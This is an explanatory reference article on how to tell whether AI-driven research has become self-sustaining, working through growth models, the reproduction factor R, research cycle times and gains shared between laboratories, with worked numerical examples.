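# Indicators that AI-driven research has become self-sustaining

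## What would it mean for AI research to sustain itself?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for work that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do in developing new AI systems. The leading AI companies already use their own models for this. A better model is also a better research assistant, so each improvement helps produce the next. Weak feedback of this kind makes research somewhat faster, but strong enough feedback could make progress speed up without the growing supply of researchers and computer chips that has driven it so far. Several measurable quantities might show which is happening.

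### The research loop

A company that finishes a new model gives it to its own staff, often before the public can use it. How they use it depends on their job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, distinguishes research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results, from research engineers, who write code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI took over engineering tasks first. By late November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and conducting experiments. In some projects they also proposed and tested ideas. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

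Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model Claude a little text and access to the computers, and it tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

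The gains improve the next model in several ways. Engineers who lose less time to crashes can run more experiments, and some of those experiments reveal a cheaper way to train. Models also produce training material. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. The company trains a successor with the better methods and material, gives it to the staff, and repeats the cycle with a more useful assistant. Some of the gain is lost because code fails review or a technique that works on a small model doesn't help a large one.

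### What goes into AI progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits AI progress into two stages. In the first, researchers, AI systems and computing power ("compute") produce better algorithms. In the second, those algorithms, together with data and more compute, produce a more capable model. Compute therefore has three uses across the two stages. Experiment compute is used for trial runs and tests, research inference compute runs the AI systems that do research inside the laboratory, and training compute is used for the final training run of a model for release.

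Algorithmic efficiency measures how much algorithms have improved. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026 the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. A laboratory with three times the chips and methods twice as efficient has six times the effective compute, but it could have achieved the same increase by buying more chips without improving its methods.

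Economists measure how much an input matters with an elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose a bakery takes on 1 per cent more bakers, buys no new ovens, and bakes 0.6 per cent more bread. The elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. If the bakers already have to wait for ovens, the elasticity will be close to zero. AI researchers, human or artificial, could similarly end up waiting for compute to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, from better algorithms to better models to faster research.

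Researchers commonly use two scales to measure AI capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests, because any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Using a slope from Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues associate each doubling of training compute with a gain of roughly 4.5 points.

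METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. The model itself may need far less time. According to Anthropic's account, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Neither scale shows why the models improved.

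### Good's argument and the number one

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

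Good's conclusion also requires each improvement to yield another at least as large, or nearly so. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this premise the proportionality thesis. Without it, every machine could design a better one forever and the total gain could still be limited. For example, if the first machine designs a successor ten points better on some scale, the successor manages nine points, the next 8.1, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 100 points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made it the central open question what return an AI gets when it reinvests its gains in intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

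The same arithmetic applies to epidemics, where the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak of 100 cases leads to 90 and then 81 new cases if that number is 0.9, and to 110 and then 121 if it is 1.1. The first outbreak will die out, but the two are hard to tell apart in the first few weeks, especially if travellers keep bringing in new cases.

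Yudkowsky's own illustration is the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod step by step out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The reaction's growth depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. At each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off, because k was still below one. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later. It climbed so slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

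For AI, the corresponding quantity is the reproduction factor (R), which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces through the research loop, relative to how much harder the next unit has become. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a mathematical model around such a number and finds that the threshold for self-sustaining improvement is one. Nothing in the model jumps at this threshold, and just above it the extra growth is so slight that an observer could mistake it for ordinary acceleration. An observer could just as easily mistake fast progress for self-sustaining progress, because a laboratory with plenty of money and chips can progress very fast while R stays well below one.

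Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, and there is good reason for caution. Fermi calculated beforehand that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody can make such a calculation for AI research, because there is no comparable theory of how hard the next improvement will be. The epidemic is a closer match in one respect, because its reproduction number falls as people become immune, much as R may fall when researchers, or their machines, have used up the easy ideas. Burtsev's model allows R to be above one for a period that ends by itself.

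### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that people often conflate. The weakest is a feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Almost any technology qualifies, including computers, which engineers use to design computer chips. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI research tools as no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

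Full automation is a stronger claim. It means that AI systems could do all of the research at least as well as people and at no greater cost, even if a company kept its researchers for legal reasons or out of habit. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes Ajeya Cotra's terms for three degrees of full automation. "Adequacy" means that AIs can just barely keep a sector producing without any people, "parity" means that removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" means that removing the humans would raise productivity.

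Acceleration in AI research is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. For example, suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and chips fixed. If its algorithmic efficiency doubles in eight months, then in another seven, then in six, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the doublings instead take eight, ten and thirteen months, the feedback still exists but is weakening.

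"Intelligence explosion" loosely means very fast, self-driven growth of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Growth can keep accelerating without meeting the stricter definition. For example, if successive doublings take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, ...), capability is still finite on any given date. But if the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 months. No physical process does that, so a model with this result must become inaccurate before the 16 months are up.

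Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Yudkowsky sketches a world in which returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, so that a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only a little more done than one. In that world such AIs are not worth the cost of building, and people keep most of the skilled work. If a company automated its research anyway, the poor returns would still slow its progress. Acceleration also does not require full automation, because the definition holds the amount of human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but a much poorer understanding of how much acceleration would follow.

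### "Recursive self-improvement"

All four ideas go by the name "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Good did not use the phrase, which Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. He applied it to a "seed AI", a single program that would rewrite itself, built for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". By 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was describing an early AI that "could design an improved version of itself", and most current uses of the term are about successors of this kind. Favaro and Clark reserve it for the end point, a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and AISI likewise ties it to automation without human intervention. Yet in his own newsletter, in the same month as the Anthropic piece, Clark described both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the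 AI labs themselves".

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that researchers use labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for fundamentally different ambitions. A model that revises its own answer comes under the same heading as one that conducts AI research.

In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both at METR, explain why they and their fellow economists stopped using the term for technical purposes. They found that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from models to better models, while the researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark require full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. The economists instead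 ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, a question that has a numerical answer, at least in principle.

### What a good indicator must do

Indicators of self-sustaining research are hard to measure because a few companies hold much of the relevant evidence. One of the inputs Cunningham and colleagues most need is laboratories' spending on research inference compute, and they found no public data on it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that most of it will take place out of public view.

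A warning also has little value if it comes after the acceleration. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading indicators because a model must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it for that task, but benchmarks reproduce real working conditions poorly. Records of what companies actually delegate to AI describe real work but arrive late. For the hardest parts of research, such as choosing a direction, the workshop's participants thought there might be little data of either kind until shortly before full automation.

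The most demanding requirement is to distinguish progress driven by the loop from progress bought with more staff and chips. A rising share of automated work is not enough to show the difference, because AI systems take over more and more of the research in both the "explosion" and the "fizzle" scenarios that Toner and colleagues describe. The scenarios differ in whether that research yields enough to drive the next round of improvement. A rising capability score is not enough either, because the inputs have also been rising. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency in a year when it also triples its staff and chips, the loop may have contributed almost nothing. The same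 doubling without any increase in staff or chips would be much better evidence that the loop is driving progress.

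## Which quantity plays the part of the reproduction factor?

Separating the loop's progress from progress that a laboratory buys with staff and chips requires a model of how research effort turns into better algorithms. Economists have had such a model for technology in general since the 1990s, and the threshold for AI follows from it in a few steps.

### Why a fixed research staff slows down

In growth models of the early 1990s, such as Paul Romer's, the economy's growth rate was proportional to the total amount of research. A growing population has more researchers, so growth should have accelerated throughout the twentieth century, but it did not. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which progress slows if the number of researchers stays fixed, so steady growth requires the number to keep rising.

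To apply the model to AI, let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $E$ research effort, which for the moment means the work of human researchers. The growth rate of efficiency, $g$, is then

$$g = \delta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant for how productive researchers are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents. The exponent $\lambda$, at most one, stands for "stepping on toes": twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ stands for "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up. One was removing duplicated text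 from training data, and the other was correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4 (invented values, used throughout this section). Doubling the research staff multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about 1.5. Doubling efficiency cuts that growth rate by about a quarter, because the next ideas are harder to find. With a fixed staff, each doubling therefore takes longer than the one before. The growth rate stays level only if effort keeps growing. In that case, 1 per cent more effort supports 1.5 per cent more efficiency.

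That ratio, $\lambda/\beta$, is the returns to research effort (r), the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (the total over time) doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a laboratory that doubles its workforce overnight does not double its technology overnight, because the technology depends on all the work done so far.

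In this model, human research alone does not sustain its own acceleration, however large r is. With a fixed staff and $\beta$ above zero, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

### Adding AI to the research staff

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise the capability $C$ of AI systems, and those systems do part of the research. Research effort $E$ now combines human researchers, experiment compute and the AI systems that run on research inference compute. Adding them into one quantity makes the strong assumption that an hour's worth of effort finds the same improvements whoever supplies it. This assumption lets the economists use the long record of human research to predict what machine research would yield. The prediction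 would be wrong if AI systems were good only at certain kinds of improvement, such as those that are easy to check, and soon ran out of them.

The loop adds two elasticities to the Jones model: $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{E,C}$, the response of research effort to capability. Their product is the percentage increase in research effort that results from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. If the product is 0.4, for example, a 1 per cent improvement increases research effort by 0.4 per cent.

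Suppose a single improvement raises efficiency by 1 per cent. The next improvement is then harder to find, which by itself would lower the growth rate by 0.4 per cent of its value (this is $\beta$). But the better algorithms also produce a more capable model, which adds 0.4 per cent to research effort. Since $\lambda$ is 0.6, the extra effort raises the growth rate by 0.24 per cent, which offsets 60 per cent of the loss.

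That fraction is the reproduction factor, so here R is 0.6. In general,

$$R = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{E,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

and acceleration is self-sustaining if R is above one. In words, the return to research, times the response of research effort to AI capability, times the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, must exceed one. If the same improvement in algorithms had added 0.8 per cent to research effort, the feedback would have contributed 0.48 per cent against a loss of 0.4. R would be 1.2, and each improvement would leave research going slightly faster than before.

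Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum, which is easy to mistake for R. The sum measures how the absolute amount of new progress responds to the current level of efficiency. It adds the direct effect, $1-\beta$, to the effect through AI, $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$. In the first example, these are 0.6 and 0.24, so the sum is 0.84, while R is 0.6. The sum and R cross one at the same moment but differ away from that threshold, so a published figure of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is. Converting the sum to the product requires dividing by $\beta$, which is valid only if $\beta$ is positive. If $\beta$ were negative, human researchers would speed up without any help from AI.

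Capability has no natural unit, and the size of each elasticity depends on the scale used to measure it. If researchers replaced their capability scale with its square, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ would double and $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ would halve, but their product would stay the same. Separate estimates of the two elasticities must therefore use the same capability scale, such as the ECI.

A shortage lowers one of the terms, so a laboratory can have excellent models and still have a low R. If agents write code faster than the staff can review it, or have to wait for chips to run their experiments, a more capable model adds less research effort and $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ falls. A lack of training data or training compute lowers $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ instead.

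The only capability that matters for R is skill at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this "narrow" capability and separate it from the "broad" capability that makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate inside a laboratory while the laboratory's products got better at medicine or law no faster than before. Broad capability would accelerate too only if its gains from better algorithms didn't shrink too quickly as the algorithms improved.

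### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev uses the mathematics of stability, which examines what happens to a small disturbance. Suppose one of two identical laboratories moves slightly ahead by luck. Its lead makes its AI researchers more productive, which tends to widen the gap, but also brings it to the harder problems sooner, which tends to narrow it. R is below one if the lead shrinks and above one if it grows.

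Burtsev measures progress by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so that every halving of the cost counts the same. The reproduction number then depends on three quantities:

$$R = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

The recursive gain $a$ is how much a unit of progress would raise later research productivity if the laboratory could use everything its AI systems produced. Operational closure $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

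With a recursive gain of 0.6, closure of 0.5 and a hardening rate of 0.4, R is 0.75. If the laboratory reorganised its reviews and testing so that 80 per cent of the gains reached the next model, R would rise to 1.2, crossing the threshold without any change in what the laboratory's models can do.

Closure is different from autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. As Burtsev notes, a laboratory where people check every result can have high closure if they check and merge good work quickly. But a fully autonomous system has low closure if its results fail evaluation or are never used in a successor. Closure can also fall as AI systems produce more, if the number of reviewers or the supply of secure computers for testing stays the same.

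### Why the two conditions are the same number

Burtsev describes Cunningham and colleagues' condition as closely related to his own. The two are identical if the loop has no delay and progress means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The following derivation is this reference's own.

Let $x = \ln A$. The speed at which $x$ rises is then the growth rate $g$ of algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation gives

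$$\ln g = \ln\delta + \lambda\ln E - \beta x$$

The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how fast $\ln g$ falls as $x$ rises while the feedback is held fixed. From the last term, this is $\beta$. The gain that actually comes back through the loop, $\chi a$, is how fast $\ln g$ rises because of the feedback. One unit of $x$ raises $\ln C$ by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, which raises $\ln E$ by $\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$, which raises $\ln g$ by $\lambda$ times as much. Therefore

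$$\frac{\chi a}{\sigma} = \frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{\beta}$$

and the right-hand side is the three-term product. The correspondence is as follows.

| Part of the loop | Cunningham and colleagues | Burtsev | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from one unit of progress | $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ | $\chi a$ | 0.24 |
| How much harder research gets | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ | 0.4 |
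| Reproduction factor | the ratio of the two | the ratio of the two | 0.6 |

The match is exact only as long as the cost of research tasks falls in step with algorithmic efficiency. When it does, economists can estimate R from growth rates and spending, and a laboratory can measure the same quantity by following AI-made improvements through its own pipeline and counting how many survive. Multiplying the three-term product by operational closure would subtract the losses twice, because the elasticities describe the extra research that actually happens and so already include them. A delay in the loop leaves Burtsev's threshold at one but affects how quickly the acceleration becomes visible.

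### R can rise and fall

Both versions of R describe the effect of a small step from where research stands today, so R can change as research advances. In Burtsev's simulations, closure improves as AI gets better, but research gets harder as capability approaches a limit, set at 1 on his scale. Putting his values for one scenario into the formula gives an R of 0.75 at the start. R rises above one at a capability of about 0.11, peaks near 1.06, and falls below one again at a capability of about 0.30. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another period with R above one.

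Cunningham and colleagues describe another way acceleration can stop, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI can improve only one of them. At first the improvements save a lot of compute. Once that process needs little compute, the other accounts for almost all of the total, and further improvements hardly matter. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50 per cent of their theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed.

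The long-run behavior of R also determines whether acceleration becomes an intelligence explosion in the strict sense of infinite capability in finite time. With constant elasticities and R above one, the equations always produce such an explosion. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If the absolute rate of progress is proportional to $A\log A$ instead of a fixed power of $A$, growth keeps accelerating but $A$ remains finite at every date. R then stays above one forever but approaches one over time.

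### When "r above one" is enough

Many discussions use the simpler test of whether r, the return to research, is above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives this test by assuming that AI systems do all the research and that research effort equals the compute that runs them multiplied by their efficiency. If the compute is fixed, algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient produce 1 per cent more research effort. The product $\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is then exactly one, and R equals $\lambda/\beta$, which is r.

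The research organisation Forethought illustrates the test with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need 6 papers, which takes them three months, and the next four need 18, which takes four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs 3 papers and takes a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. The first case corresponds to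 an r of about 0.63 and the second to an r of about 1.7. The dividing line is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers are writing them and the pace stays constant.

Ord defines r differently. He makes the same substitution in the Jones model, finds that the absolute rate of progress is proportional to $A$ raised to the power $1+\lambda-\beta$, and calls that exponent r. With the values used here, his r is 1.2, while Epoch AI and Forethought's r is 1.5. Both definitions place a laboratory on the same side of one, but their values are not comparable.

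Published central estimates of r for software fall both above and below one, so it matters whether the test's assumptions hold. One doubtful assumption is that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Epoch AI warns that progress probably also depends on experiments, which better software may not make much cheaper. If a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency raised total research effort by only 0.6 per cent, R would be 0.6 times r, and r would have to be about 1.67 for R to reach one.

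It is also unclear which kind of efficiency r refers to. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the compute needed to run one. The two often improve together, but not necessarily at the same rate. Forethought avoids this problem by defining a doubling of software as any improvement, whether in running compute or in skill, that raises the AI systems' total research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the proportionality true by definition, but it also makes r harder to measure, because most of the available data are about training compute.

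### When AI does only part of the research

The other assumption, that AI does all the research, is not yet true of any laboratory. Tadepalli works out what happens when some tasks still need people. He objects that the simple test treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Taken literally, the test implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

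In his model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, and AI can do a share of them. Progress raises both that share, which he calls capability, and the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, which he calls efficiency. Each has its own return to research effort, and acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns are above one.

The extreme case, in which a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, shows why. Suppose the laboratory has 100 researchers and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. The researchers all move to the remaining tenth and get ten times as much of it done, so the laboratory can produce at most what 1,000 people could without AI. Making the AI systems a thousand times cheaper to run would not raise that maximum, because the tasks left to people limit output. To double it, AI would have to take over half of the remaining tasks.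 Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, which raises the limit, but the principle is the same.

Improving capability without efficiency fails to make research self-sustaining for a different reason. If AI learns to do more of the tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. The number of AI researchers then does not grow, and progress slows when the number of researchers is fixed, whether they are human or AI.

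In this model R is still the ratio of feedback to hardening, but the response of research effort to better AI changes over time. As technology advances, R approaches the smaller of the two returns. Someone who saw only rapid efficiency gains could therefore estimate R to be well above one even if people were about to become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's own estimates, however, suggest that efficiency is currently more likely to be the limit. His model is also incomplete because it leaves out both experiment compute and training compute.

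### Fast progress with R below one

Feedback can speed up research a great deal without reaching the threshold. Suppose a laboratory's staff and chips grow at a steady rate and would double its algorithmic efficiency once a year without help from AI. If AI systems then contribute with an R of 0.5, each of these doublings produces half a further doubling through the loop, which produces a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The total is two doublings a year.

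The same result follows from the Jones model. For the growth rate to be steady, the push from growing outside inputs must balance the drag from harder ideas. Feedback cancels a fraction R of the drag, and what remains is $1-R$ of it. With constant elasticities, long-run growth is therefore

$$g = \frac{g_0}{1-R}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate without feedback. An R of 0.8 eventually makes progress five times as fast, and an R of 0.9 ten times as fast. In all these cases the progress still depends on outside inputs. The loop multiplies what the extra people and chips contribute, and if their numbers stop growing, progress slows down.

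The growth rate takes years to reach its new level and rises the whole time. The table shows how fast efficiency would be growing, as a multiple of the rate without feedback, if the feedback began suddenly at year zero. The figures are calculated from the Jones model, with $\beta$ at 0.4 and an initial growth rate of one doubling a year.

| R | After 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 5 years | Long run |
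|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | no limit in the model |

After one year, an observer would have to distinguish growth 1.3 times as fast as before from growth 1.4 times as fast, and the data are far too imprecise for that. Progress is accelerating in all three rows, but only in the last would it keep accelerating if the outside inputs stopped growing. Acceleration in a laboratory that is still hiring people and buying chips therefore does not prove that R is above one.

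Suppose instead that two laboratories each double their algorithmic efficiency every six months, one with an R of 0.5 and the other with an R of 1.2, and that both then stop adding staff and chips. A year later, under the same assumptions, the first would be doubling its efficiency every 7.7 months and the second every 5.3 months. Leading laboratories are unlikely to run this experiment on purpose, so analysts have to estimate how much of the growth came from added staff and chips and subtract it.

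Even with fixed inputs, progress can be very fast for a while when R is below one. Forethought considers a laboratory that has just automated all its research, with software that doubles in the first month and an r of 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current pace of progress from software, hardware and spending combined. In one scenario Burtsev simulated, R never rises above about 0.18, yet feedback still shortens the time to reach a distant capability level from 96 years to 74. These times depend on assumed values and are not a forecast, but they show how the effect of weak feedback can accumulate when the capability level is distant.

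An R above one does not require fast progress either. Consider a small laboratory with fixed staff and chips that doubles its algorithmic efficiency every 24 months and has an R of 1.05. With $\beta$ at 0.4, it would be doubling every 23 months five years later. This acceleration would be self-sustaining but hard to notice. More money and researchers would speed up the laboratory, but in Burtsev's basic model they would not change R, because a faster laboratory gets the benefits of feedback sooner but also reaches the harder problems sooner.

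## How do cycle length, sharing between laboratories and money change the threshold?

How soon anyone would notice an R above one depends on how quickly improvements come back through the research loop. For a new training method, the cycle includes training a model with it, testing that model and giving it to the research staff. In Burtsev's model, a small lead over an otherwise identical laboratory can grow at most R-fold in each cycle, so its growth rate cannot exceed

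$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, a lead needs a little over ten months to double. With an R of 1.05, it needs at least seven years.

Real leads would grow more slowly, because a laboratory approaches this limit only if the rest of its research is extremely fast. Suppose again that R is 1.5, the cycle is half a year and $\beta$ is 0.4. According to Burtsev's equation, a laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency once a year would double its lead every six years. With ten efficiency doublings a year, the lead would double every 17 months, and with a hundred, every 11 months. At that rate, extra staff and chips would hardly help, and only a shorter cycle would make much difference.

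Extra researchers may stop helping even sooner. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the huge numbers of AI researchers that automation would allow, because people or machines can work in parallel only if they can divide the research into useful tasks and recombine the results.

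Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. In Forethought's central case, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is used to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but still happens.

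Retraining causes a more significant delay if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software that would reach infinity in 5 months without retraining takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

### Ord's argument about infinite growth

Such a simulation can reach infinity only because nothing stops the cycle from getting shorter. Ord shows that AI improves in steps, since a laboratory must train a model before using it. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability remains finite after any finite number of cycles. It can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then, which requires the generation time (the length of one cycle) to approach zero.

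Trips must also shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, by the same arithmetic as for doublings. They fit if each trip takes half as long as the last, but not if the trips take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on. The size of each gain hardly matters. Capability becomes infinite within a finite time in the first case even if every trip adds a single point, while in the second it is finite on every date even if every trip squares it.

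The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. Suppose every trip around the loop takes a year, and capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 to 3, but the generation time stays at a year, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software around the model) in seconds, but the model stays the same, so the gains soon run out. Designing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord suggests that growth would accelerate while the loop moves from human to machine speed, continue at a fast but steady rate once the loop can get no shorter, and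 then level off. This could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Observers should therefore record how long an improvement takes to reach the researchers' own tools. Ord suggests requiring companies to report generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can release small updates more often without shortening the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress.

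### Gains that pass between laboratories

Laboratories also learn from each other by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Burtsev describes this with a reproduction matrix, which has a row and a column for each laboratory. Each entry is how much a unit of progress at the column's laboratory adds to progress at the row's laboratory, relative to how much harder research is getting there. For two laboratories that each have a factor of 0.7 internally and receive 0.4 from the other, the matrix is

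$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose laboratory A makes an improvement of one unit. The table follows its effects, counting each cycle as one multiplication by the matrix.

| Cycle | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. This joint reproduction factor is called the spectral radius of the matrix. The laboratories can sustain acceleration together, though neither could alone. Someone studying only laboratory A's internal research would measure 0.7 and conclude that the loop was too weak. Comparing the laboratories would be just as misleading, because A's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09 even as both advance. A shrinking lead shows that R is below one only if the laboratories do not share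 their gains.

Both laboratories also have to gain from the sharing. If A still receives 0.4 from B but B receives only 0.1 from A, the joint factor falls to 0.9. If B receives nothing, the joint factor is 0.7, the same as without sharing.

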